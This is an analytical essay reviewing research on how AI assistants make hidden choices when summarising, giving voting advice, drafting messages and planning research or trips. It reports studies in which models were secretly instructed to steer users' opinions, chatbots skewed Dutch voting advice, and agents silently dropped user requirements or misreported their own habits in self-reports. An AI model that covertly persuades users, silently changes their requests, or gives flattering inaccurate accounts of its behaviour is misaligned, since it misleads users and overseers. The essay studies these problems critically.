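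When asked only for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B added a broader conclusion for 71 of 100 medical abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 14. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell to 8. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer of Amazon reviews, but it changed the tone about as often as before (15.2% of the time, against 14.5%), and the share of summaries that focused on the opening of a review rose from 7% to 22.9%. Asking a model to be accurate and unbiased may therefore help less than the user expects.

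These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts generalize from particular models to AI as a whole. Still, advances in general ability have not obviously fixed the problem. The two newest models that Alessa and colleagues tested, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the tone of Amazon reviews about 27% of the time, compared with 16% for the much older GPT-3.5, though neither is a frontier model. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared five frontier models with human writers and found that the human summaries were better. Their lead grew when the comparison used newly written human summaries, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The study measured the quality of the summaries but not what readers went on to decide.

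### Fifteen parties reduced to one

A voter who asks a chatbot which party suits her is asking for a very short summary of a long list. Shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested how well chatbots do this.

The authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the profiles of fictitious voters and asked for voting advice. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots had to name the three best-fitting parties for each of 1,500 profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, which would add up to more than 1,500, so the size of the test is unclear. The authority compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that ask voters about 30 questions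 and match their answers to the parties' positions.

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA and two other parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

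The favoured parties were also leading the polls, at 20% and 16% according to GMA News' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*. The profiles were not a sample of Dutch voters, so comparing the 56% with those polls could understate how much too high it was. If each of the 15 parties in parliament had the same number of profiles, a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have put these two first only about 13% of the time.

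Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side "sucked up all the votes in that corner". He thought a language model might pick a party that fits the voter's general direction and looks like a safe choice. This can't be the whole explanation, since the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, and it is a young right-wing party with less media coverage. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test in early 2026 in which chatbots also favoured certain parties, but not simply the best-known ones. They recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, while some models never put Venstre first, although it has long been one of the country's largest parties.

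The Dutch authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, mainly because nobody can check how they reach an answer. It asked the companies to prevent this use and argued that any AI system giving voting advice should meet EU law's strict requirements for high-risk AI. The test didn't show that anyone voted differently, but it showed how hard this kind of choice can be to notice. A BBB supporter whom a chatbot directs to the PVV sees a plausible answer and no sign that a closer match existed.

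### Can a summary be neutral?

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes a standard of "assistant neutrality". She reasons that AI answers increasingly appear above search results, or at the press of a button on a phone, so they affect what people see before they reach any website. The most important factors are then which company's assistant answers first and how it builds the answer and credits its sources.

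Under the proposal, no contract could tie a phone's or browser's assistant button to a single company, and users could easily switch assistants. Assistants would have to disclose what they relied on, with links where feasible. Competing assistants could license search indexes and important data on fair terms, and public statistics would include the share of answers that credit their sources. Srinivasan cites Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an American law against unfair competition, as the legal basis. The proposal deliberately leaves out rules on how assistants rank results or lay out a page.

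That restraint makes the proposal easier to enforce, but it also means "neutrality" here is mostly about competition between companies. An assistant could give either headphone summary and still comply, as long as it linked to the ten reviews.

A stricter rule would require the content itself to be neutral, which many people doubt is possible. Michel Schimpf launched Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that answered questions about party manifestos before Germany's 2025 election, and even he told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that "there is no such thing as non-biased information". A peer reviewer raised the same doubt about the paper by Alessa and colleagues, objecting that a shift in emphasis or tone might be reasonable editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts where such judgment should not apply, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer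 was not persuaded and wrote, "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

One of their examples supports the critics. An Amazon customer praised a tablet's price and apps at length, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by saying she was returning it. GPT-3.5's summary was mostly about the faults and the return. The summary counted as a distortion because the label changed from neutral to negative, though a shopper might well find it more useful than the original. Grawitch's *AI Overgeneralizes Science* makes a related point about Peters and Chin-Yee's findings, that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for.

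The critics are right that a summary can't be neutral, but some summaries are fairer than others. For the buyer who wants a lasting present, the upbeat headphone summary is worse than the cautious one, and we can see that without a perfectly neutral version to compare them with. The lack of a neutral option also doesn't justify hiding the choices behind a summary. StemWijzer's makers surely affect the results by choosing the questions, but voters can read those questions. Wahl.Chat's designers chose to rely on manifestos, which are hardly impartial, but they had the chatbot attribute each claim to the party that made it and tell users when a party hadn't addressed a point.

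### What disclosure could still do

The simplest improvement is to put a number in the summary. "Most reviewers like the sound, but three of ten say the left earpiece stopped working within three months" takes no more space than the upbeat version, and it lets the buyer decide how much the fault matters without clicking on anything. Links take more effort, and Srinivasan cites research that associates AI overviews with fewer clicks on the pages below them. A link to "the three reviews that report this fault" would at least be more useful than links to all ten, because it leads straight to what the summary compressed.

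Counts can mislead too. If five of the ten reviewers wrote within a week of getting their headphones, those five could not have known about a fault that takes months to appear, so "three out of five" is more informative than "three out of ten". In a summary of research, counting dissenting sources could make three weak studies look stronger than one large trial. It would help more to keep the limits of the finding, such as "in a 26-week trial".

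A list of sources also leaves out the ones the assistant never consulted. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on the day's news. The best systems answered about 95% of factual questions correctly, but which outlets they cited depended partly on how their developers had engineered the search and partly on legal considerations. A reader could check every link and still not know what other sources were available.

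Quan and Shen doubt that disclosure alone will solve the problem. A bare "AI-generated" label won't, because a hotel guest who reads it still can't see which complaints are missing from the summary.

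## Drafted text and the user's own view

A draft can settle a user's decision, whereas a selective summary affects what she knows when she makes it. Other people will also read the draft as her own words.

Suppose a user borrowed $900 from her sister Anna in the spring. Anna texts to ask about it because her car needs repairs. The user pastes the text into an assistant and types "reply to my sister about the money". The assistant writes:

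> Hi Anna, I'm so sorry this has taken so long! I'll send the full $900 by Friday. Thank you for being so patient with me.

The user specified only the recipient and the subject. The assistant chose to say that she owes all $900, to sound guilty, and to commit to repaying it Friday. She may think of the debt as $700 because she has since paid Anna's $200 share of a birthday dinner, or she may have hoped to pay it off at $300 a month.

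Nothing reaches Anna until the user presses send, so the user keeps formal authority over the message, but she is now correcting a draft instead of writing her own. She will probably notice if it sounds too gushing and cut the exclamation mark, but she is less likely to notice that the $200 is missing, because nothing in the draft mentions it. If she sends the message as it stands, she has promised money by Friday and can't back out without letting her sister down.

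### How much of a draft survives editing

People tend to use a draft when one is available, and it influences what they send. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), 228 Japanese and American participants had a "Generate Draft" button for two work emails. About 77% used it both times (97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans). Some drafts were in a "high-context" style, which leaves a lot implied, and others were in a "low-context" style, which spells things out. The finished emails moved towards the draft's style.

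Losing some control over style is fairly minor, but drafts also affect content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that the share of people who took no side in an essay was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote without one. An increase of that size would turn 20% into about 34%. If participants chose how much to use the model, the heavy users may have cared less about the question. But the same paper gives examples of models changing an essay's claims when asked only to correct its grammar, a task that leaves very little room for discretion.

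Careful editing doesn't fully remove a model's influence on how a user's views come across. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers gave their views on a political proposition and wrote a paragraph about it. A model then used what they had provided to write another paragraph, which they edited until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs had started with a model, formed different impressions of the writers and their opinions from the two versions.

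### An assistant that secretly takes a side

In all these cases, the model's influence was more or less accidental. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of deliberately biasing the assistant. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used an editor that suggested more text whenever they paused, which they could accept a word at a time. The suggestions came from GPT-3, which had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (for half of these participants) or bad (for the other half).

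With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3 started to agree with a writer who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before her latest sentence to keep it arguing for its assigned side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and may well follow a user who has made her view clear, but a request like "Reply to my sister about the money" doesn't reveal the user's view.

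Independent judges then labelled the posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. With an assistant on the "good" side, participants were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the "bad" assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. (The figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. That would take the favourable share from 28% to about 44%.)

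Laziness explains part of the effect, which was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on opinion (Cohen's d) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, while the effect on the writing was about 0.5. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some participants posted arguments they hadn't come to believe.

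Only 10% of the people who shared the opinion in the model's suggestions noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30% of those who held the opposite opinion did. About 20% of the second group believed that the model had influenced their argument.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) points out that paid crowdworkers have less reason than people writing for themselves to check that a suggestion matches what they mean, so experiments like this one may overstate the influence of longer suggestions.

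### Warnings that didn't help

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, some used an autocomplete tool that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the tool. Those who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments can't account for the whole shift.

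In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant typed "In my view", and the auto-complete tool continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants who had the tool moved from their original opinions towards the position its suggestions favoured, while the control group didn't. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

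It isn't clear why this happens. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may infer their views from what they have just written, adjust their views to match it, or have the tool's arguments fresh in mind. The first two explanations don't easily explain why attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions, although reading the suggestions could still have changed what they wrote. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing tended to disagree with the tool to begin with, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

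The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Mor Naaman, a co-author, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, which studied a problem closer to the one with Anna. Their 2,610 participants talked to a flattering chatbot about real conflicts with people in their lives. A label warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

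Distrust does seem to help people resist persuasion in an open argument. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Perhaps people can discount an opponent's arguments once they suspect a motive, but find this harder when a suggestion flatters them or appears in the middle of a sentence they are writing.

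### Scripts for private life

These experiments involved essays on set topics. The largest study of what people do with assistants in private is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

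They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, she has acted against her own values even though she understood the facts and knew what she cared about.

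Researchers can rarely tell what a user's values are from a transcript, so the study mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the chance that a conversation could disempower the user. The kind most relevant to drafts is potential for "action distortion", which arises when a user largely hands over actions that depend on her values. Such delegation counts even if the result suited her.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The researchers also used Opus to describe and group the patterns without exposing anyone's messages. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass unless the human chose "severe".

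Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for action distortion was rarer but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

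When users did hand over actions, they most often had the assistant script them completely. Some asked what to say to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The assistant told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users answered with comments such as "perfect" and "I'll send this", then came back for the next message. They had asked for a script, so they knew the assistant was choosing the words, but they didn't necessarily know what other replies it could have written or why it preferred the one it gave.

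Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or around 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, making comments like "It wasn't me."

Users' ratings don't provide much protection. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs of actual action distortion were rated much lower, presumably because these users had already seen the results. Most people rate a draft before anyone has replied to it, so a developer that trains on such ratings may reward scripts that feel good to receive. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score answers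 during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

Conversation logs don't show what the user did next. A user who says "I'll send this" may not send it, or may rewrite half of it first, so log-based estimates of how often people use scripts word for word may be too high. Estimates of regret are almost certainly too low, because the study looked at each conversation separately and could count regret only if the user came back to the same one and expressed it. The logs also can't show what the user would have written alone. Someone who freezes whenever she has to discuss money might get closer to what she means with a draft than without one.

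### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could change what millions of people think by slightly biasing its assistant, as the co-writing experiments might suggest. To study this in something closer to ordinary use, they built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The rest had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their mind.

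The researchers treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

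The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings for it. Its users still rated it as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

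### Why the results differ

The rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect on people's views. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for persuasion had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no more.

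The amount of argument probably matters too. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI's advantage over champion debaters and other skilled persuaders largely to how much information it can present quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A passing remark has room for little information, so it loses most of that advantage.

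The most useful evidence comes from a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran on the same service before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the roughly 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues had found on the same subject, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a hidden bias can change opinions on this service when the user spends a whole conversation on the subject. The co-writing experiments kept users on the subject throughout and measured their opinions minutes later. They also had users write an argument, which seems to change opinions more than reading one. The assistants in the 2023 experiment pushed some people further in the direction they already leaned, while the covert chatbot always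 argued against the user's view (it picked a side at random for people who had none).

The eight-week result is therefore reassuring about political opinions, at least when a company changes only its chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about drafts. Basic income seldom comes up, but every request for a draft gives the assistant a chance to influence the user on the subject she is about to commit herself on. The experiment also measured what people thought, not what they sent, and the draft to Anna can promise $900 by Friday without changing the user's mind about anything.

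It would also be harder to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by giving a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether the answers become more politicized. An auditor could also check whether an assistant's drafts contain more apologies or concessions than what people write alone. But only the user can tell whether she wanted to make a particular apology.

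She can make that easier by deciding what she thinks before she sees a draft. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. Software can also help. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an email tool that draws out the user's preferences, because people tend to give a drafting assistant vague instructions. In a test with 16 people, its first drafts were clearly better than those from an ordinary assistant, and using it took less mental effort. If the user had typed "I owe her $700 and can pay $300 a month", the assistant would have had little left to choose except the tone.

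## Research and planning assistants that fill in missing details

People who want help with an unfamiliar subject or a trip often can't supply the missing details, because they don't yet know which ones matter. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel plan based on the unstated assumption that the user has a car. A user who relies on public transport might book her accommodation before she notices.

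Suppose a user types "plan me a long weekend in the Lake District", a mountainous part of northern England, without saying how she will get around. The assistant could ask whether she drives and let her decide. It could state an assumption ("I've assumed you'll have a car") and carry on, which leaves the choice to the assistant but lets her see it and object. It exercises hidden discretion only if it assumes a car without telling her and, for example, recommends a farmhouse four miles from the nearest bus stop.

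### What researchers leave out of a first question

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, AI systems that plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report. People use them for questions they can't answer themselves, but developers typically train and test them on questions that already contain every necessary detail.

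To find out what real questions lack, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between an agent called DR Tulu and three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, who asked about their own research. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question until they got one that was. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked precise terminology; and 33% lacked preferences, such as criteria for a comparison. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

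The pairs include only questions that failed at the first attempt, so they don't show how often people's questions are incomplete. Three people are also a very small sample. But the pairs give a realistic picture of what people leave out, and Wen and colleagues used it to damage good questions in the same ways.

The researchers took questions from three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite them. It removed the scope, replaced technical terms with generic words, removed the preferences, or did all three. One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that helps blood clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. The version without scope was about bleeding in general. Two of the researchers checked the rewritten questions by hand.

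Three agents then answered both the complete and the stripped questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the reports. Let q be the complete question, a the report on it, and a′ the report on the stripped version. If S(a, q) is the score of report a as an answer to q, the effect of the missing detail is the average of

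S(a′, q) − S(a, q).

Both scores use the complete question, because that is what the user wanted to know. An agent can therefore get a low score even if it gives a good answer to the question it received.

### Well-sourced reports on a different question

The agents got much lower scores when a question lacked all three kinds of detail. On ResearchQA, the largest of the benchmarks, Tongyi's score fell from 0.84 to 0.33, DR Tulu's from 0.79 to 0.29 and GPT-5.4's from 0.61 to 0.22. Across all three benchmarks, the drops ranged from 26% to 65%. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, since most of the real first questions lacked only one kind of detail. Removing scope or terminology alone still lowered scores significantly in most comparisons, while removing preferences generally lowered them less.

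When the question about tranexamic acid no longer mentioned a tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report was mostly about bleeding in the lungs, with some discussion of nosebleeds. A doctor whose patient was bleeding after throat surgery would have received a competent report on other kinds of bleeding. The report's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Sometimes the agent guessed well. One question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. DR Tulu's report covered severe cases even when the question no longer mentioned severity, and it got full marks for both versions. Another question was reworded to say "a base" instead of "sodium hydroxide" and "a mineral adsorbent" instead of "zeolite". The report still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score went up.

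Wen and colleagues also measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to. They could do this on only two of the benchmarks, and not for Tongyi, which doesn't give explicit citations. DR Tulu's precision was about 50% on complete questions and 51% on questions fully stripped of their details. GPT-5.4's was 71% and 69%. Neither change was statistically significant. A reader who checked every source therefore could not tell from the citations that the report answered a different question from the one she had in mind.

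The agents seldom warned the user that details were missing. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the runs by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and proceeded, or did not acknowledge that anything was missing. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. On fully stripped questions from the two academic benchmarks, 73% to 93% of runs did not acknowledge the missing details. Agents stated assumptions more often on the third benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in about half its runs.

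GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs on fully stripped questions, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in less than 2% of runs and the other two never asked. Missing scope was the most common gap in the junior researchers' own questions. It may also be the hardest to notice, because a question can look complete without a stated scope, as one about tranexamic acid and bleeding does.

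### Where the missing words come from

To see what filled the gaps, Wen and colleagues traced the words in the agents' searches. They looked for each word, or part of a word, first in the user's question, then in earlier searches, then in documents the agent had already retrieved, and credited it to the first place it appeared. When a question lost its scope or terminology, a smaller share of the search words came from the user and, in most cases, a larger share came from none of these sources. Wen and colleagues suggest that these words came from the model's training. For example, an agent told only about "bleeding" might start by searching for "pulmonary hemorrhage", even though neither the user nor any document had mentioned the lungs.

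Part of this shift occurs simply because a stripped question contains fewer specific words to borrow. The agents' use of what they read is more informative. On fully stripped questions, all three retrieved more documents they hadn't seen before, but none took more of its new search terms from those documents, and DR Tulu and Tongyi took fewer. All three also jumped between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. A person new to a field would often instead pick up its vocabulary from the first few articles and then search again with better words.

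DR Tulu may have chosen lung bleeding because that was a common association in its training data. If so, it acted much like an assistant that books the kind of hotel most travellers prefer, even though this user wanted something else.

### Why stated assumptions went with worse reports

Wen and colleagues compared runs that stated an assumption with runs that showed no awareness of a gap. The runs that stated an assumption lost more quality in three of the four kinds of stripped question, but this probably isn't a reason for agents to leave their assumptions unstated.

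Agents are more likely to notice large gaps in a question than small ones, and large gaps lower a report's score more. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with small gaps, which lower each report's score by 5 points, and 100 with large gaps, which lower it by 30. The agent states an assumption in 10 reports from the first group and 40 from the second. The 50 reports with stated assumptions lose an average of 25 points, and the other 150 lose an average of 15. Stating an assumption therefore appears to lower scores by 10 points, although it had no effect on any of these reports.

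Wen and colleagues offer much the same explanation, although they didn't test it. A fair test would give an agent the same questions twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions and once without. But the scores wouldn't measure the main benefit. If a doctor asking about tonsils got a report that opened with "I've assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs", the report would still score low, but the doctor could stop reading after one line and ask again.

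Asking first would interrupt the user but save her the wait. *IDRBench* (2026) compares research agents working alone with the same agents allowed to ask questions. The runs that Wen and colleagues analysed had no user to reply, so they can't show how much better the reports would have been if the agents had asked.

### How eighteen models handle everyday requests

Song and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, including travel, household bills, job applications and business plans. They gave 86 tasks to 18 models, three times each, for 4,644 runs in total. The models could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, working from a sheet of private facts, and was to reveal some of them only if asked. Qwen3.8-27B then labelled each run for 23 behaviours and was not shown which model had produced it.

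One of these habits is how the model deals with missing information. The trip to the Lake District could go in any of five ways:

| Label | What the trip planner does |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks whether the user drives, and holds back anything that depends on the answer |
| Proceeds and asks | Gives her a plan by car and asks whether that suits her |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Gives her a plan by car and tells her that it assumes one |
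| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Recommends the remote farmhouse as if she had a car |
| Omits dependent content | Lists places to visit, but leaves out how to reach them and doesn't explain why |

The label depends on how the model handles the first missing fact that could change the result. A model that asked about a user's budget and then assumed, without saying so, that she had a car would count as one that asks, so the labels could miss some hidden discretion.

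An assistant can also make hidden choices when a user's requirements can't all be met. A user might want three nights beside a lake in August, with breakfast, for $300. If that's impossible, the assistant could say so, with or without offering alternatives. It could also silently change the request, for example by planning two nights, or falsely present it as feasible, perhaps by listing three nights at $300 without mentioning that breakfast costs extra. In either of the last two cases, the assistant has decided which requirement to give up, and the user may not find out until she pays.

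Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, and when requirements conflicted, they explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative. The smaller GPT and Claude models were less consistent. Qwen models and Google's models, Gemini and Gemma, more often left assumptions unstated and broke or changed requirements without making this clear. Google's models did so especially often when requirements conflicted.

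These habits were fairly stable. A profile built from half the tasks was closest to the same model's profile on the other half about 90% of the time. But models from the same maker did not always have especially similar profiles. Song and colleagues scored the similarity between pairs of profiles, with 1 meaning identical. The three GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93 with one another, while the three Claude models averaged 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 average for all pairs of models.

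The labels are far from exact. When three people applied them to 17 runs, all three agreed in only 47% of cases. When at least two agreed, Qwen3.8-27B matched their label 84% of the time. People rated the simulated user's messages as natural, but a simulated user doesn't bear the consequences of a model's choices, so the study describes how models behave but doesn't measure how much trouble they cause.

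### Asking a model about its habits, or telling it to change them

Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own habits, which would take much less effort than observing them. They asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each of the 23 habits, ten times per question, and told them to report their typical behaviour rather than the ideal. A model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour on 51% of the habits, compared with 33% for random answers. The answers matched the behaviour of the other models almost as well, at 49%, so they contained very little information about the particular model.

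Some of the answers made the models' behavior sound better than it was. When asked what they did about conflicting requirements, the models always chose "explains the incompatibility and offers alternatives", but they had done this in only 43% of the relevant cases. For missing information, 62% of the answers were that they proceed and clearly identify their assumptions, which they had done 36% of the time. Other answers made their behavior sound worse. Most reported that the models applied the user's requirements inconsistently from one version to the next, but this was less common in practice than in the answers. A user who asks an assistant whether it will tell her about its assumptions therefore shouldn't put much weight on the reply.

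She could instead instruct it to tell her. Song and colleagues tested instructions on two of Google's models, Gemma 4 31B and the smaller Gemma 4 12B. For each habit, they told the model to adopt whichever behaviour it had shown least often. Extensive use of emoji and other decorative symbols rose from 17% to 98% of runs in the larger model and from 3% to 97% in the smaller one. An instruction to ask questions both before and after the first answer also worked fairly well, raising that behaviour from 6% to 53% in one model and 62% in the other. On average, though, the requested behaviour rose only from 3–4% to 21–23%.

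The instruction about missing information had little effect, raising the requested behaviour from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and not changing it in the smaller one. It told the models to leave out the affected part without explanation, because that was what they did least often. Few users would want this, and the result doesn't show whether "tell me what you're assuming" would work.

Training had even less effect. Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5 with two different methods, and Gemma's overall profile hardly moved towards Claude's.

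### Recognizing a gap without mentioning it

An assistant may make silent assumptions because it does not detect that a request is ambiguous, or it may be able to classify the request as ambiguous when asked but still answer without mentioning this. Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

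GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when it had to answer them, it asked for clarification 0.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 recognized 76% and asked for clarification on about 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, for about 5% of ambiguous questions and about 5% of clear ones.

The "knowing" in the title is somewhat generous. GPT-4o also labelled 62% of the clear questions as ambiguous, so it told the two kinds apart much less well than the 80% suggests. The "not showing" also needs qualifying. Su and Cardie's prompt asked for an answer, which discourages questions, and they sorted responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A response such as "Aileen Quinn, if you mean the 1982 film" would therefore count as an answer, just like "Aileen Quinn" alone. Their test shows that the models rarely asked for clarification, but it doesn't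 measure how often they assumed a meaning without saying so.

When Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately, but none asked for clarification more often and most asked less. GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguous questions fell from 80% to 62%, though four of the ten models got better at it. Su and Cardie suspect that having supporting text makes a question look answerable. If so, a research assistant that searches before it considers what the user meant may be less likely to ask.

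Newer models have similar trouble. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 211 mostly Chinese questions with deliberate ambiguities. Across ten models, detection of the ambiguities averaged 45% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed ambiguities and false alarms. A reminder that the question might be ambiguous raised the average to 65%, so the models could apparently detect many ambiguities that they missed without it. But accuracy on the questions rose only from 29% to 34%. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that models rarely mistake an incomplete problem for a complete one, but underestimate how much is missing.

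Newer models don't always ask for clarification more often than older ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions for placing pieces, and some of the instructions were ambiguous. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 24% of text-based turns, and GPT-5.5 did so in 9%.

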